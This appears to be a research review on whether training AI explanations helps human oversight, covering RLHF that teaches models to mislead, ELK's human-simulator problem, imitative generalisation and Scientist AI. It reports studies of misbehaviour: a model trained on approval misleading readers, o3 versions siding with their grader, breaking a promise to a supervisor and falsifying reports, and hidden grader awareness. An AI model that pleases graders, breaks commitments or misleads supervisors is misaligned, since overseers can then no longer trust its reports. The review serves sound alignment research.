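The type of explanation can matter. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) used explanations that picked out relevant evidence and described how it supported the verdict. People who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw none. Specific evidence may make flaws easier to notice, although selective evidence could still mislead.

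The reward used in training also matters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. When the reward imitated human approval, the model's answers barely improved, but people became much more likely to accept the wrong ones. In one version, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

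Wen and colleagues then rewarded the model only for correct answers. Its answers improved, and it misled people far less than after training on approval. But its arguments were generally unconvincing and left many people unsure. In the published examples, the model stated its answer before arguing for it. The earlier calculation for predict-then-explain models showed that an outcome reward can't directly improve an explanation that comes after the answer.

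### A reward based on human decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train explanations to improve decisions, the third outcome. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text. They collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, then had GPT-5.4 summarize each post and write a new one of the same length from the summary.

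Each explanation was a list of two to six hints, each beginning "Look for". The hints could point to features of the text but not state who had written it. Shu and colleagues chose this format so that readers would check the text themselves instead of adopting the AI's verdict.

They first had three leading language models write the hints. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers used these hints to make 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The volunteers recognized 61.2% of the human-written texts but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones.

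The wording of the hints may have contributed to this. Many hints emphasized features that people associate with human writing, such as informality, even when an AI had written the text. People recognized AI-written texts 65.3% of the time when the hints emphasized features such as polish and balance, and 37.3% when they emphasized those associated with human writing. The texts in the two groups may also have differed, so the hints might not account for the whole gap.

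The next step was to train a simulator to predict people's decisions. A fixed copy of Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter language model, reads the text and the hints, and five small networks use its activations to estimate the probability that a person will answer "AI". The simulator's forecast is the average of the five estimates. On new texts, the simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions, compared with 60.8% for a version that didn't receive the hints. The hints were therefore strongly related to what people decided.

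Shu and colleagues compare the simulator's score of 71.0% with a limit of 72.9%, which they got by always guessing the most common decision for each text and set of hints. But each combination had only about four decisions, so this calculation would have given a limit of about 69% even if people had answered at random. The true limit is probably lower than 72.9%, which makes the simulator's score surprisingly high. A more important test is whether its forecasts lead to better hints.

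To train the hints, let q be the simulator's probability that a person will decide correctly. The reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

The reward is 0.78 if q is 80%, 0.31 if q is 50%, and −1.30 if q is 10%. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 20% to 10% lowers the reward as much as a fall from 80% to 40%, so the reward especially discourages hints that are likely to mislead. Training uses GRPO, with eight sets of hints for each text. The model isn't given the correct answer, so it has to infer who wrote the text and find hints that will lead a person to the same conclusion.

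### Results with human readers

Shu and colleagues tested the trained hints with 693 new volunteers, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. They compared their method with three others, all starting from Qwen 3.6. One was explain-then-predict with an outcome reward, in which a verdict followed the hints. Another replaced the human decisions used to train the simulator with a language model's decisions. The last trained the model to write the kind of hints that a language model preferred. The table gives estimates of human accuracy, adjusted for differences between texts and between people:

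| What the model trained on | All texts | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| A language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Outcome reward | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A language model's preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The model trained with the outcome reward correctly identified who wrote 85.7% of the test texts, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time. The published examples show the hints without the verdicts that followed them.

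One of the AI-written texts was a student's request for help with building a computer processor. The outcome-reward model's explanation included "emotional vulnerability and personal stakes" as features to look for, which would make most people think of a human author. The explanation from the model trained on human decisions included "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals".

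The human-decision method has a substantial 9.1-point advantage over the outcome reward, but it also used 21,263 human decisions that the outcome-reward model did not receive.

The groups also differed greatly in size, with 230 people in the human-decision group and 119 in the outcome-reward group. Shu and colleagues attribute this to random assignment, but assigning people to each group with equal probability would almost never produce such a large difference. The comparison could still be fair if the website was more likely to assign people to some groups than others. But if more people left some groups before making any decisions, those who remained may have differed between groups in ability or motivation.

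### Why a language model was a poor substitute for people

Collecting human decisions is slow, so training the simulator on a language model's decisions would be convenient. Shu and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 make the same number of decisions as the volunteers. The model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. The researchers suspect the model could already recognize AI writing. If so, it could often decide correctly even with poor hints, and its decisions would contain less information about which hints people need.

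The model was also far more consistent. Guessing its most common decision for each text and set of hints would have been right 95.3% of the time. This made its decisions easy to simulate, and the simulator trained on them was very accurate. But the simulator is of limited use for training explanations meant for people, because it predicts the model's decisions rather than theirs.

A different prompt might have narrowed the gap. Qwen had instructions to decide whether an AI or a human had written the text, but none to predict what an ordinary person would conclude or to ignore its own expertise. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a language model could imitate human readers better.

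Training on a language model's preferences worked even less well. When Qwen judged which of two sets of hints was better for an AI-written text, 83.6% of the sets it chose emphasized features of human writing. People given hints from a model trained on those choices were right 51.0% of the time, about the same as with the original hints.

### How far the result extends

Training on human decisions produced better hints than the alternatives, but we don't know how much those hints improved on people's unaided judgment, because no group judged the texts without hints. No group saw only a verdict, either. People who adopted the outcome-reward model's verdict would probably have been right much more often than 63.7% of the time. Hints without a verdict make more sense when people need to make their own judgment, or when they can't trust the AI's answer.

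The hints may also have worked by giving away the verdict. They couldn't label a text as AI-written, but words such as "calibrated" and "carefully balanced" strongly imply it. Readers may have learned to recognize AI writing, or they may just have inferred the verdict from the tone of the hints. Testing the same people later on new texts without hints would help show which happened.

The volunteers were unpaid visitors to a research website who could stop at any time, and Shu and colleagues collected no information about their age or background. During the first stage, the site revealed the correct answer after every decision. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback strongly affects whom people trust. A simulator trained on these decisions may be less accurate for people who never find out whether they were right, or for other tasks, such as medical decisions, where mistakes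 do more harm and readers may have relevant expertise.

Training could also exploit the simulator's errors. The simulator learned how people respond to hints from three language models, so its forecasts may be wrong for very different hints. A model could earn a high reward for hints that work on the simulator but not on people. Shu and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from its original wording, which should reduce this risk. The improvement among real readers suggests that exploitation wasn't a serious problem here, but it could become one with longer training.

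Like the rewards based on a second model's predictions, this reward doesn't require the hints to be sound. It favours true conclusions only because the developers supply the correct label. If they supplied an incorrect label, the same training would produce hints that steer people towards the wrong answer.

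## Could this design help people supervise more capable AI?

The hints that helped people recognize AI writing came from training on texts whose authors the researchers already knew. People who supervise a very capable model may have no known answers to train on, and may have to approve plans they can't fully follow, based on explanations they can't judge. Training a model to explain and predict together might help, because checking a prediction is often much easier than checking the reasoning behind it.

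Suppose a model reads each proposed change to a large computer program, explains the risks and predicts whether the change will cause a crash within a month. Engineers who can't follow the explanations can still check whether the predictions were right. If rewarding accurate predictions also improved the explanations, the engineers could use the explanations to learn how to judge a change that is too dangerous to try out.

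### The argument and its premises

This hope rests on four premises:

1. People can check a prediction even when they can't judge the explanation.
2. Accurate predictions on hard questions need good explanations.
3. The model's predictions depend on the explanations it writes, so rewarding accuracy improves those explanations.
4. People can understand the explanations and apply them to questions whose answers nobody can check.

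If all four hold, scoring predictions produces explanations that people can use to supervise models that know more than they do.

Earlier experiments found exceptions to the last three premises. Small models solved mazes after writing search records for different mazes, so a model can be accurate without a good explanation (premise 2). In other models, the answer was largely fixed before the explanation began (premise 3). One model identified AI writing very accurately, but people given its hints did only slightly better than chance (premise 4).

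Models relied more on their explanations when a question was difficult for them, so Premise 3 may hold best where supervisors most need help. But a question that is difficult for people may be easy for a more capable model, which could then answer it without using its explanation.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a more general reason to doubt premise 2. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They think the second could easily cost much more to train. The best way to predict biology might then be to train large networks that nobody understands. Such a network would presumably still contain accurate information about proteins, but premise 2 requires an explanation in words, and learning to put the information into words might be what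 makes the second model more expensive to train.

### Predicting what the labeller will say

Premise 1 seems the safest of the four, but it holds only if something other than human judgement determines the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The software then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

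Some plans, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, would produce footage that looks good but a bad result. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to label the answers.

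This training could produce either of two reporters: a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If people label every training example correctly, both get a perfect score, so the developers can't tell from the score which one they have. The two reporters give different answers only when a plan would fool people.

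Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, the direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000.

Explain-then-predict has the same problem whenever people supply the labels. A model can earn the full reward by predicting a reviewer's mistake and writing an explanation that justifies that mistake. It could instead write that the diamond is gone but the reviewer will think it is safe, which would be very useful to a supervisor. But an outcome reward doesn't favour this candid explanation over the misleading one.

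Predicting human choices between gambles avoids this difficulty, because people's choices are themselves what the model has to predict. The engineers who count crashes avoid it only partly. If they base the reward on an automatic log that misses some crashes, the model will learn to predict the number of logged crashes instead of the actual number.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the labels. For example, one person could secretly plan the tampering and then label the result, which would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could still succeed by imitating a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would then miss any trick that depends on physics people don't understand.

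Other proposals change the reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among events that fit the footage.

These counterexamples are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that work however capable models become. The counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice.

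### Evidence that models learn to please their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a real training run. Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

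They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style showed whether the model followed the grader's preference or the users'. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and fictional European laws.

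Later versions sided with the grader more strongly against all three rivals, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and leadership, the results changed much less between versions. This suggests that later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

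| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78, and the late version's explanations often stated the choice openly. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

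The evidence comes from only one training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

A model that gives the answers its grader will approve earns the same reward as one that gives true answers, as long as the grader is right. If answers are scored against events, as forecasts are, a model can score well only by being accurate. But when a person or another model does the grading, looking correct may be enough, which weakens premise 1 for the questions that people find hard to check.

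Reading the explanations won't always reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a monitor examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though the model never mentioned grading in those episodes. Penalizing models for what their explanations contain can also teach them to leave things out.

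### Imitative generalisation

Another approach is to have people make the predictions. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed searching for a background text that would help people predict data they have no time to study. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) explained the idea more simply and gave it its current name.

Let z be the text, x a question and y its known answer. The search looks for the text with the highest score:

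score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P_human(y | x, z)

The prior is how plausible people find the text before they see any data. P_human is the probability people assign to the correct answer after reading the text, and the sum is over all questions in the training data.

Barnes's example is a set of dog photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network might learn to recognize huskies by the white pixels at the bottom of the picture, and then fail on photos of huskies on grass. Suppose the search compares two sets of instructions on ten photos, and people who follow either set give the correct label a probability of 90% each time. They consider the first set to have a 1% chance of being right and the second a chance of one in a million:

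| Instructions | Log prior | Log probability of the ten labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf." | −4.61 | −1.05 | −5.66 |
| "It's a husky if the bottom half of the photo is white." | −13.82 | −1.05 | −14.87 |

Both sets of instructions fit the data equally well, so the search picks the sensible one, which has the higher prior probability. But a bad rule that fits the data better can outweigh the prior. If the rule about white pixels gave each correct label a probability of 99%, it would become more probable than the other instructions after 97 photos. The search would then need to find a better description of huskies.

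People can't rate every text that the search considers, so the full procedure uses models that imitate them:

1. People judge the plausibility of some texts, and of some answers given a text. Two models learn to imitate these judgements.
2. The software searches for the text with the highest score, using the two models in place of people. As the text changes, people provide new judgements to keep the models accurate.
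3. People read the best text and use it to label a random sample of the new photos.
4. A final model learns to imitate those labels, and labels the remaining new photos.

In step 3, people decide how to apply the instructions to huskies on grass. The final model doesn't have to work this out from photos of huskies on snow, because its training examples come from the new photos.

In explain-then-predict, only the model itself has to be able to use the explanation. The model may rely on a private code, or learn to predict well after writing a false rule. In imitative generalisation, the model that predicts from the text learns only to imitate a person. As Christiano points out in a comment, it isn't trained to match the data, so any new information about the data has to go into the text. Many of the rewards based on a second reader also require that reader to be able to use the explanation,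 but the reader is usually a model with its own habits. Imitative generalisation also uses a single text for the whole dataset, which rules out inventing a new reason for each question.

The method is therefore meant to ensure that premises 3 and 4 hold. People predict from the explanation, so they must be able to use it. But Christiano and Barnes both describe serious difficulties with the method, and Barnes calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

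One problem is that finding the best text might be far harder than training a network to predict directly. Training can follow a gradient to improve a network's parameters, but a long text has no gradient to follow. If the search is that hard, developers would have little reason to use the method. Barnes suggests that people could propose texts and a model could learn to imitate their proposals.

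A few pages of notes also won't make a person as good as someone who has practised on the data for years. Christiano considers much longer texts, such as a library of facts and rules of thumb. Two models could debate what the library implies about a question, quoting short passages for a person to judge. The method would then depend on debate, which might fail.

Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. Everything a network learns about images would fill an extremely long text, and it is even less clear how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding. Barnes considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels. But somebody would have to check the labels, because a part that detects snow would predict just as well if it were labeled "husky".

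The final model could also give catastrophic answers so rarely that none appeared in training, as a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of the answers. In a later comment, he doubted the whole approach, because a text that had to compete with a neural network might end up looking much like the network's parameters.

Christiano and colleagues also objected in 2021 that even if the search succeeds, the text that predicts best might not use familiar concepts. People might be able to use a description of the vault in unfamiliar physics to predict the camera footage without learning whether the diamond is still there. Premise 4 would then be false, because people could use the explanation to predict but not to answer the question they care about.

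### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a newer version, with a formal argument for its safety.

The system first rewrites its training data to separate claims from facts. A newspaper's statement that a drug works becomes "this newspaper said that the drug works", while a direct measurement remains a fact. A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given all the data. Suppose many newspapers repeat a company's claim that its drug works, but the trial data are weak. The Predictor might give a 95% probability that the next newspaper will say the drug works, and a 30% probability that the drug works.

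This design directly addresses the problem of predicting the labeller. Whenever the training data contain someone's claim, the system must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why the person made it. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even on subjects where nobody has observed the truth directly.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. For example, the question might be whether most people will choose a certain gamble, and the Explainer might propose that people ignore small losses. If the Predictor considers this 80% likely, and gives the gamble a 90% chance of being the popular choice if it is true and 40% if it is false, the answer is

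0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

The explanation affects the answer through this calculation, which supports premise 3. If the Predictor gave a direct answer of 10%, that would contradict its own estimates, and training would penalize the inconsistency. But false estimates can also be consistent, so only the data can correct those.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people receive its predictions. A forecaster whose reward depended on later events could learn to influence them, for example by causing a bank to collapse by publishing a forecast that it will. Developers may therefore score predictions against a fixed set of data, but may not select a version of the Predictor because its published forecasts later came true.

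Separate software decides what to do with the predictions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the separate software compares these estimates with safety limits before allowing the installation. *AI Safety* treats this as one part of a larger system with independent checks.

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns Predictors that would cause serious harm by repeatedly underestimating danger. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

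probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't reward such errors. The paper doesn't measure R or C in a working system.

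### Objections to Scientist AI

A central objection is that "the drug works" might come to mean "people would say that the drug works", which would make the Predictor a human simulator after all. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many observations, including measurements, articles and contradictions between experts, so the true meaning should fit the data more simply. This is a version of premise 2, and they present it as an assumption that developers would need to test. One test they suggest is checking whether the answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

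The Predictor might also contain information it can't put into words, which would undermine premise 3. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge, but they argue that a hidden goal would have to show up in the explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training would penalize. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio defended a weaker standard, under which such a system may withhold knowledge but its confident answers can be trusted.

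*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents. Bengio and colleagues' proof doesn't cover every way this could happen. Developers can build an agent around the Predictor, and their paper leaves the safety of such agents to other work. It also excludes deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data, and interactions between several Predictors.

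Bengio and colleagues also don't provide a finished algorithm for the step that separates claims from facts, only a list of what it must achieve. Wiblin (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Bengio, reports critics' concern that the system may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio and colleagues argue that their approach could in principle retain the predictive abilities of ordinary language models with the same data and computing power, but they haven't tested this.
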